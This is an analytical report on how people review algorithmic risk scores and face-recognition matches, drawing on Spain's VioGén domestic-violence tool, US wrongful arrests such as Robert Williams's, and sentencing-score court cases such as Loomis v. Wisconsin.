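Under the interior ministry's current protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), an officer interviews the woman and fills in a form about the violence, the man's behaviour and her own circumstances, marking each warning sign as present, absent or unknown. The officer should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents. The woman must stay at the police station until the officer has completed an assessment, which the police can revise for up to 72 hours.

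A formula gives each warning sign a weight, and the ministry keeps the weights secret. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) explains that the version introduced in 2019 calculated both the risk of another attack and the risk of a lethal one. If the second risk was high, the software raised the level by one step and alerted the judge and prosecutor. The officer saw only the final level.

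Each level comes with compulsory protection, in addition to the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | Examples of protection | Reassessments after the first follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | Within 90 days (60 if a court has imposed restrictions) |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the man's movements, a request to make him wear a tracking device | Within 7 days |
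| Extreme | Permanent police protection in person | Within 72 hours |

For anyone above low risk, the first follow-up takes place after a court rules on whether to impose restrictions, and no later than 15 days after the initial assessment. The deadlines in the table apply from then on. If the man attacks again or breaches a court order, the police repeat the initial assessment. Judges receive the result but decide for themselves whether to issue a restraining order.

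After seeing the automatic level, the officer may raise it because of signs that the form doesn't capture. The officer may not lower it.

### What the 95% figure means

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) traces the figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure for a 2024 investigation, republished by The Star, but they may have been repeating the earlier result. The formula has changed since 2014. According to AlgorithmWatch, the 2019 version almost doubled the number of high-risk cases, which could have made officers more or less inclined to raise the level.

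An agreement rate can't show whether reviewers catch errors, and this one is especially hard to interpret because officers aren't allowed to lower the level. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it, which counts as acceptance. Officers also influence the level before they see it, because they decide which warning signs to mark as present. An officer who is worried about a woman might mark a doubtful sign as present and get a higher level without overriding anything.

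Officers may also accept a risk level they doubt because raising it commits the police to more patrols or checks. A police union told the Times that some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each.

The ban on lowering the level is still reasonable if missing a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who is safe, because it rules out the most harmful kind of mistaken override. But when officers are this busy, unnecessary protection takes their time away from other women.

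### Lobna Hemid

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid. A police officer entered her answers to 35 questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was free the next day. She obtained a restraining order, but her family and friends said he largely ignored it. Seven weeks after the assault, he stabbed Hemid, 32, to death.

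The police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the formula or the answers were at fault. But the officers seem to have had little information. The police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that the police had not interviewed them. Staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the police had not spoken to them either.

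Hemid's case illustrates a weakness in this kind of review. The officer who checks the risk level is often the one who supplied the answers it is based on. If a frightened woman leaves something out, the officer can't discover it by reviewing the result and has to find new information, for example by questioning the neighbours.

A low rating can also influence judges, who are supposed to provide a further check. In 2016 VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, as negligible. A judge then refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later.

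### What the deaths and the fall in repeat attacks can show

According to interior ministry figures in the Times investigation, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. The newspaper also examined reports from a Spanish judicial agency, covering 2010 to 2022, on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. It found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

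These figures are alarming, but they don't show how many ratings were mistakes, because a woman correctly rated as low risk can still be harmed. The rating could be useful even if 14% of women at low risk suffer further harm, as long as women with higher ratings would suffer it much more often without protection. This is hard to check because protection should reduce attacks on the women at most risk.

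The deaths also have to be compared with the number of women at each risk level. In 2024, 83% of active cases were rated negligible or low, but only 56% of the women killed in the judicial reports had those ratings. On these figures, women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed, despite receiving more protection. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the active cases come from different years, but it suggests that the ratings reflect risk to some extent, even though most of the women who died had one of the two lowest.

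The judicial reports do not cover every death. The ministry counts 247 women killed after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and 2024, but it refused to disclose their ratings. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, says that 55 of the 247 had a low or negligible rating. This combines the 55 from the judicial reports with the ministry's total, which makes the share look far too small.

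Killings are also so rare that even an excellent reviewer would miss many. The 247 deaths amount to about three for every 10,000 women who reported violence. At the rates above, about two of the 8,300 women with the lowest ratings would be killed, and officers would have to identify those two. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

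The ministry's main defence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the Times that without it "we would have more homicides and gender-based violence". He may well be right, because a woman's protection used to depend more on the experience of the officer she met, and VioGén gives every force the same questions and minimum measures. In 2017 his team found that the tool scored 0.66 to 0.8 at separating men who attacked again from those who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Those scores are similar to or slightly better than those of the American pretrial tools.

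However, there is no comparison group of similar women whom the police assessed without VioGén. Spain was also introducing specialised courts, prosecutors and police units during this period. The share of repeat attacks could also fall if more women began to report less dangerous men.

Even if VioGén caused the whole fall, the software and the compulsory protection might account for all of it, with no contribution from the officers' power to raise the risk level. The deaths don't show whether that power helped either, because nobody knows how often an officer had information that should have led to a higher level.

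### What data on overrides would show

The ministry should already have much of the data needed to test the officers' judgement. Morondo Taramundi writes that courts receive the automatic result and also the officer's assessment if it differs. Researchers could link both risk levels to the protection each woman received and to any later attacks.

Suppose the software rates 1,000 women as low risk, 140 of them would suffer further harm at that level of protection, and officers raise the level for 50. Officers choosing at random would pick about seven of the 140, while officers choosing well would pick many more. But the women they chose would receive more protection, so the records would not show which of them would otherwise have suffered harm. This is a form of the selective labels problem that makes bail decisions hard to judge.

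One solution is to compare officers, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. Where women are assigned by chance to whichever officer is on duty, officers who often raise the risk level should see similar women to officers who rarely do. If women with the same automatic level suffered fewer attacks when they saw an officer who often raises it, raising the level probably helped. The comparison should also count attacks on everyone else, in case extra protection for some women left others with less.

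Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. This technique, called cognitive forcing, did not make participants more accurate in the heart-sound experiment. It could still be worthwhile in Spain because it would record what officers thought before they saw VioGén's risk level. The ministry could then see how often officers independently agreed with VioGén and how often they gave up their own view.

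### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the government announced a major reform, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer give the lowest old rating, "negligible" or "no risk", and the police must enter more information about each victim. The new platform had been running since October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in summer 2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025).

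Removing the lowest level guarantees every woman at least the measures for low risk. It may also stop judges from being falsely reassured, as the judge in Escarraman's case may have been. But it doesn't by itself make the software better at identifying which women are in danger. If nothing else had changed, the new low group would combine women with an 8% rate of further harm and women with a 14% rate.

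Sanz Gallardo says the reform aims to give officers more room for judgement. But the protocol gives them little more room when they review the risk level, because they still see the automatic result first and can still only raise it. The pressure to collect better information is a more promising change. Under the protocol, officers should leave as few answers as possible marked "unknown", and at follow-ups they can also consider information from other institutions when deciding whether to raise the level.

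Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of this has worked. By August 2025 the ministry had disclosed no further technical details of the new version, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025). In November 2026 Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults in both versions, as Sánchez (2026) reports in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*. Those records could show faults in the software, but not whether officers correct its ratings.

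On 1 December 2026 the acting interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, announced a further change, a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry drew up the new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce them. Better indicators could help both officers and the software, but they would not show whether officers know when to overrule the software's risk level.

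### The Basque and Catalan tools

The Basque police use a different tool, EPV-R, which adds up points for 20 warning signs. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) re-examines its developers' results for the original version. The developers had studied 1,081 men whose partners had reported them, 269 of whom the police had classed as severely violent. The tool identified only 129 of the 269, or 48%. It also wrongly classed 151 of the other 812 men as severe.

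If the developers had set the cut-off at 8 points instead of 10, the tool would have identified about 65% of the severe cases. It would have caught 46 more men and raised about 133 more false alarms. Many people would accept that exchange, though the police would need enough officers to act on the additional alarms. The 48% figure measures how well the tool recognised past violence rather than how well it predicted future attacks. A later study of EPV-R in Mexico found that it identified 70% of severe cases.

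In one Basque case, a judge caught such an error. The tool rated a woman's former husband as low risk, but the judge concluded that the risk was high because the man was stalking her and their daughter, which the tool did not take into account. The judge had been unable to find out how the tool produced the score. He also pointed out that a defence lawyer can use a low score to argue against restrictions on the man.

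In Catalonia, prisons use RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. It combines 43 risk factors into a rating of low, medium or high, which goes into the report a judge receives when the prisoner applies for parole. Prison staff make the final decision on their own assessments. If they rarely depart from the score, it may not be because they trust it. The Blavatnik School of Government quotes a criticism that many of them distrust RisCanvi and have no training in how it works. As with defendants jailed before trial, nobody can tell whether a prisoner kept in prison because of a high rating would have reoffended.

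## Face recognition and wrongful arrests in the United States

To check a face recognition match, a US detective needs information the software doesn't have, such as where the suspect was at the time of the crime. In many of the known wrongful arrests, the police instead had someone compare the faces again. Similarly, a Spanish officer can best check VioGén's rating by finding information the software lacks, such as what the neighbours heard.

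### How a police search works

The police start with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for faces in a database of mugshots or driver's licence photos, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An analyst reviews the list and may send one candidate to the detective as an "investigative lead". Under many police policies, a lead is not an identification, and an arrest needs other evidence.

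A high similarity score doesn't mean that the software has probably found the culprit. According to an expert statement published by NACDL (2019), an association of US defence lawyers, a score of 99% is not a 99% chance that the two photos show the same person. The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is the wrong person.

Large databases contain many lookalikes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with good photos, modern software can wrongly match fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers. Police searched 49 million photos in the Robert Williams case, according to Criminal Legal News. Even at an error rate of one in a million, a search that size would wrongly match about 49 photos of strangers.

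### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, five watches disappeared from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A loss-prevention worker watched the security footage and saw a Black man in a St. Louis Cardinals cap, according to PBS. Detroit police sent a blurry still to the Michigan State Police, who ran a search in March 2019. The search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match.

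A Detroit detective then put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up with those of five other people. He showed the line-up to a security contractor for Shinola, who picked Williams. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same poor footage, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, the civil rights group that represented Williams. The detective left these weaknesses out of his application for an arrest warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

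The software, the state police and the contractor had all compared Williams with the same footage, so the detective's three apparent pieces of evidence were really one. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the police took no statements from people who had been in the shop and collected no fingerprints or DNA. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. WGCU (2020) reported his lawyer Phil Mayor as saying that nobody asked Williams for an alibi before the arrest.

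A detective eventually said, "I guess the computer got it wrong." The prosecutor dropped the case but said Williams could be charged again if a witness from the shop picked him out of a line-up. Someone who had seen the thief in person would have been a better witness than the contractor, but could still have mistaken Williams for him.

### Why a second look at the face adds so little

A line-up normally tests a suspicion that began with something else, such as a tip or a fingerprint. An innocent suspect then has no particular reason to resemble the culprit, so a witness's identification of the suspect is some evidence of guilt. Face recognition removes this protection because the software selects suspects for their resemblance to the culprit.

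Suppose, using invented figures, that police receive 1,000 leads and half of them point to the real culprit. A witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 80% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. Checking the suspect's whereabouts clears 80% of innocent people but also wrongly clears 4% of guilty ones. Under these assumptions, the risk of arresting an innocent person depends heavily on how the police came to suspect them.

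| Check | Guilty suspects remaining | Innocent suspects remaining | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Line-up, innocent suspects are not lookalikes | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Line-up, innocent suspects are lookalikes | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| Location | 480 | 100 | 83% |
| Line-up with lookalikes, then location | 384 | 60 | 86% |

The general rule is

odds of guilt after a check = odds before × (share of guilty suspects who remain / share of innocent suspects who remain)

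An ordinary line-up multiplies the odds of guilt by 8, a line-up with lookalikes by only 1.33, and the location check by 4.8. A detective who treats a line-up with lookalikes as an ordinary one will think the suspect is 89% likely to be guilty, when the true figure is 57%.

Checking a suspect's location works because looking like the thief doesn't make someone more likely to have been near the shop. The check is imperfect, since an innocent person who was home alone may be unable to prove it.

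### How well people catch false matches

People can reject some of the false matches that software accepts. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photos, without telling them what any software had concluded. Most of the pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would have matched. The volunteers wrongly accepted fewer than 10% of these false matches when the algorithm was on a lenient setting, and about 21% when it was on a strict one. A strict setting produces fewer false matches, but the two faces in each remaining pair look more alike.

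The volunteers also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches. By the rule above, their judgement that two photos showed the same person would multiply the odds by about 8 on the lenient setting and 3 on the strict one. A careful second look at good photos is therefore stronger evidence than the line-up with lookalikes in the example.

The volunteers saw clear, front-facing portraits, while police usually have worse images. The portraits came from a collection of about 2,100 people, and Edakoth and colleagues expect larger databases to contain closer lookalikes. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made volunteers more inclined to reject matches. The choice of software also matters, because volunteers' error rates varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy.

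A detective usually knows that the software has suggested a match, which makes an independent judgement harder. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether the faces in 78 pairs matched. After each answer, participants saw the result from a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still far below the system's.

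When the system was wrong, participants became less accurate, and they gave up a correct answer in 138 of the 774 decisions where this happened. They also rejected some correct advice. The accuracy formula implies that their final answer was wrong for at least 14.5% of the pairs the system had judged correctly. The task was harder than a detective's in one respect, because the faces disappeared after two to ten seconds.

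Earlier experiments found similar problems. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge the faces without a label. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the answers of a system that was always right, but no participant matched its perfect score. Participants who saw only a yes or no, rather than a similarity score, became more inclined to say two photos matched.

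Hua and colleagues note that trained facial examiners reliably outperform novices, who get 20–30% of standard tests wrong. Examiners learn to compare individual features instead of relying on a general impression. Experience alone is not enough, since some professionals who compare faces at work do no better than people who have never done it. Even an excellent examiner can't recover details missing from a blurry still or tell where the person in a licence photo was on the day of the crime.

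### What Detroit changed

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The settlement also set new rules, which the court can enforce for four years (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*).

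The most important rule is that a match and a line-up together can no longer justify an arrest. Detectives also need independent evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. They may not hold a line-up until something other than the match links the suspect to the crime. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a line-up without such evidence "rigged".

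Two examiners and a supervisor must also approve each lead. This may catch obvious mistakes, but all three look at the same faces. A more informative rule requires examiners to report how many other photos of the suspect were in the database. If the database held five photos of a man and the software picked only one, its failure to pick the other four is a reason to doubt the match.

Witnesses now see one photo at a time, and nobody may tell them that software suggested a suspect. The line-up can't include the photo that the software found, but a different photo of a lookalike can still mislead a witness. This rule would have made no difference in Williams's case, because the detective had already used a different photo of him.

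Detroit's rules are much stricter than just calling a match a lead. Orlando's policy also calls a match a lead, and it requires officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", which an officer could interpret as permission to compare the faces again. In August 2025 Orlando police arrested Beau Burgess after the software matched a suspect to a decades-old mugshot of him and a hotel employee picked him from a line-up. The state attorney dropped the case, according to Right on Crime, a conservative group that campaigns for criminal justice reform.

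### Wrongful arrests in 2025 and 2026

Burgess was one of at least three people wrongly arrested in 2025. In April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent six months in jail and is now suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police had no evidence to corroborate the match, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

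Other cases became public only in 2026. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank fraud committed there. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that detectives relied on the face recognition match and their own comparison of the photos. The detectives did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

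Independent evidence helps only if the police act on it. Robert Dillon's lawsuit concerns his 2024 arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Face recognition software gave his photo a similarity score of 93%, and a restaurant employee picked him from a line-up. But other evidence indicated that the suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The police had also searched licence-plate records and found no sign of his car nearby. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police told the court none of this when they asked for a warrant.

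In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective who allegedly arrested him for cheque fraud based only on a face recognition match. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling leaves room for dispute about what counts as corroboration. If a line-up is enough, the ruling would not have protected Robert Williams, who was picked out of one.

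As of June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests. Its list of the states responsible did not include Kentucky, so Osorio's case brings the total to at least 16. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man arrested by Jacksonville officers, but the ACLU may already have counted him. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine wrongful arrests as of March 2026, while the ACLU listed 14 in April.

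Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which face recognition produced more false matches for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. The list alone can't show how much of the racial imbalance comes from the software, because the imbalance also depends on whose photos are in the databases and whom the police search for.

### The case for using it

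A face recognition search can give the police a name when they have no other leads. Face recognition helped convict Andres Rafael Viola of offences involching child sexual abuse material. The psychologist Fitzgerald (2026) discusses his case alongside Burgess's in a lecture. Detectives also follow up anonymous tips, many of which are wrong, and a wrong tip does little harm if they check it properly. Detroit police similarly argue that the software only generates leads.

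Ordinary police work also leads to mistaken arrests, often because a witness picks the wrong person. Another article in Criminal Legal News cites a 1989 survey of prosecutors, which suggested that at least 80,000 witnesses a year identify suspects in the United States. If just 1% were wrong, there would be 800 mistakes a year, far more than the known errors involving face recognition. On clear photos, the best software is also much more accurate than the average person.

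In cases like Dillon's, the police used face recognition software alongside eyewitnesses rather than in place of them. The software supplied a lookalike and the witness picked him, so the search made the problem of eyewitness error worse. For this reason, Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that telling officers to take further steps can backfire.

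The argument for using face recognition to generate leads still holds despite this objection if the police follow rules like Detroit's. Mayor, Williams's lawyer, said officers could take a lead and then do "old-fashioned police work", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU as a whole, however, considers any police use of the technology deeply problematic. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned it.

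### Why the known cases can't give an error rate

Sixteen wrongful arrests over about seven years could mean that the technology rarely leads to one, or that most never become publicly known. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many people were arrested after a search and how many of them were innocent. Neither number is known for the country as a whole.

The known cases are probably an undercount. An ACLU brief (2024) cites a Washington Post report that police seldom disclose their use of face recognition. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and an innocent one may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Even detectives may not know where a name came from. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator told police in two counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Her arrest didn't become public for almost five years.

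Counting known wrongful arrests also doesn't measure how often review works, because a detective who checks an alibi and drops an innocent suspect makes no arrest. Nor does it measure how often detectives dismiss a correct match and let a culprit go.

Detroit's settlement required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether independent evidence supported each one. The audit could show how often police acted without such evidence, but not how many of the people they arrested were innocent. Measuring how often police follow wrong leads and reject correct ones would require them to log every lead and record what later evidence showed about each suspect.

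## Consent and challenge: what patients and defendants can know and refuse

A suspect who never learns of a face recognition search can't dispute the match, even if a detective was supposed to check it carefully. Human oversight gives power to the reviewer, but the person affected by the decision may have none. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that oversight researchers study whether the judge or doctor exercises sound judgement, but seldom whether the defendant or patient can understand and question the result.

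A patient can usually decline a test or treatment, so a hospital needs the patient's consent. A defendant can't decline a sentence but can contest it by examining and disputing the evidence and offering other evidence.

### Eric Loomis's risk scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report that the judge ordered before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three.

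The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

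Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his arguments 7–0.

Loomis mainly argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a chance to check it. In 1977 the US Supreme Court had ruled against a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had never seen. Loomis said he was in a similar position because Northpointe treats the weights in COMPAS as a trade secret. The Wisconsin court disagreed because he and the judge had received the same document. Loomis could check its 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and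 could argue that the scores were wrong.

This answer deals with only half of the problem. It was fair that the judge had no secret information about Loomis, but the fact that the judge did not know the weights did not make the scores more reliable.

Loomis also argued that he was entitled to an individualized sentence, whereas COMPAS compares people with groups. Someone who has never been violent can get a medium or high score for violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age and have done poorly under supervision. The court agreed that a score could not justify a sentence by itself, but thought it useful alongside other information. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

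Loomis's last argument was that COMPAS took gender into account. Because the method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought the tool might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of gender without knowing how the tool used it, holding that including gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

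### A score that judges may consider but not rely on

The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. A score can't be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

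These limits are hard to apply because, when the choice is between probation and prison, a judge who decides that a defendant can't be supervised safely has also decided on prison.

It is also unclear when a score is determinative. If seeing the score changes the sentence in five cases out of 100, it was decisive in those five and made no difference in the other 95. A score that was never decisive would be pointless. The court may have meant only that the other facts must be enough to justify the sentence. That rule is coherent but weak, because the same criminal record can often justify either of two sentences, and the score can still lead the judge to choose the harsher one. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which leaves the same difficulty. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that due process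 should not depend on whether a secret score was determinative.

Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, but people are poor at identifying what influences them. For example, the Dane County commissioner was confident that his risk tool affected outcomes, but a randomised trial found no sign that it did.

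The judge also said the scores reinforced his view of Loomis's record. But COMPAS is based largely on criminal history, so he was partly counting the same evidence twice. Detroit police made a similar mistake when they treated several comparisons with one blurry video as separate evidence against Robert Williams.

### Whether warnings can replace the weights

The court's main safeguard was a written warning in every background report that includes COMPAS scores. The warning must tell judges that:

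- the weights are secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

A judge who reads Wisconsin's warning may give the scores less weight, but can't tell which of them are wrong. Suppose 1,000 defendants have high scores and 400 of those scores are mistaken. A judge who responds by ignoring a quarter of the scores at random will, on average, ignore 100 mistaken ones and 150 sound ones. Of the 750 scores the judge still uses, 300 are mistaken, so the share is still 40%. In the Lahore trial in which warnings helped doctors, each piece of advice had its own rating, whereas Wisconsin's warning is the same for every defendant.

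The defendant may be able to find the error, but only with the right information.

| Possible error | What would expose it | Could Loomis check? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact, such as too many arrests | The questions and answers | Yes |
| Too much weight on a correct fact | The weights and data on outcomes | No |
| Comparison with an unsuitable group | Data on that group | No |
| An important fact that the tool ignores | A full list of the facts it uses | Only in part |

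Even checking the facts behind a score is of limited use without knowing how they are weighted. If Loomis had found that he had 10 previous arrests instead of 12, he could not have shown whether the correction would lower his scores. The Public Safety Assessment used in Dane County has published weights, so a defendant there can work out whether a correction would change the recommendation.

Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in Loomis, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, which she called a mistake. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would show whether a judge had taken the warning seriously, which the ruling doesn't ensure. The judge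 who sentenced Loomis had never seen most of the cautions in that warning, but the court upheld the sentence because he had given the scores little weight.

The law professor Danielle Citron objected that people tend to follow automated decisions even when they suspect a fault, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). Later studies of American judges only partly support her concern, because judges often overrule risk scores. But most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did no better than chance at choosing which scores to overrule. A sceptical judge therefore offers little protection to a defendant whose score is wrong.

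### Later rulings

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) describes legal precedent on these tools as still fairly limited, and courts have disagreed about how much a defendant may see.

| Case | What was at stake | What the person could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis, Wisconsin, 2016 | Probation or prison | Scores, questions and answers | Judge may consider the scores, with warnings |
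| Walls, Kansas, 2017 | Type of probation supervision | A cover page with scores for general topics | Violation of due process |
| Flores, New York, 2021 | Parole, in a civil lawsuit | Scores, then the underlying models through lawyers and an expert | Company must hand over the models |
| Martin, Iowa, 2024 | Years in prison before parole | Risk levels only | Judge may consider them |

John Walls was facing probation in Kansas for making a criminal threat. A tool called the LSI-R rated him as high risk, which allowed the judge to place him under stricter supervision. His lawyer asked for the questions, his answers and the points for each, and the judge refused. In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the refusal violated due process because Walls could not challenge information that the law required the sentencing judge to use. The court's order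 did not cover proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. Walls therefore won access to the questions and his answers, which Loomis already had in his own case, plus the points for each answer.

Iowa's supreme court has been less generous. In 2018 it declined to decide three constitutional challenges because the defendants had not properly raised them at sentencing, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018). Demetrias Martin's lawyer did object. A judge had to decide how much of Martin's 25-year robbery sentence he must serve before he could get parole, from 50% to 70%, a difference of five years. The background report rated him "high" for violent reoffending and "moderate/high" for continued victimisation, with no explanation.

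The judge said she could give the ratings only minimal weight because she didn't know what they were based on. She chose 70%, mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community. The Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024) upheld the sentence. A defendant who has notice of a risk assessment must present evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in it, and Martin had presented none.

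The court had a fair point about procedure, since Martin's lawyer had the report for about two months and could have called its author as a witness or asked for more time. But the author may not know how the tool works either, and it is hard to prove that a rating is unsound without the information behind it. The judge's caution was sensible, and it shows that secrecy also hurts the state, because a risk assessment is of little use if a careful judge has to disregard it.

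A New York case is the best evidence that courts can protect a tool's trade secrets and still let someone test it. People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued the state's parole board, partly over its use of COMPAS. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13 and had a high COMPAS score for violence. His lawyers argued that COMPAS sometimes counts youth toward a higher risk of violence, although under the constitution youth makes a person less blameworthy.

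*Flores v. Stanford* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2021) describes how a judge ordered Northpointe to hand over its statistical models for two scores and the data on its comparison group. Only lawyers and approved experts could see them. Northpointe then tried to exclude the plaintiffs' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who had publicly criticised COMPAS. It said that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The court let her see the material under strict rules.

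Most defendants can't afford such an expert, and a court can't repeat the exercise at every sentencing. One independent test of the models, with published results, would make that repetition unnecessary and help everyone the tool scores.

Access to the formula would not have helped all the plaintiffs, though. According to Northpointe, all but one of those named in the suit at that point had favourable scores when the board refused them parole. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes a decision in which the board praised Lawrence Bartley's low COMPAS score and then found a "reasonable probability" that he would break the law again. If the complaint is accurate, Bartley needed to know why the board had overruled the score.

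### What doctors have to tell patients

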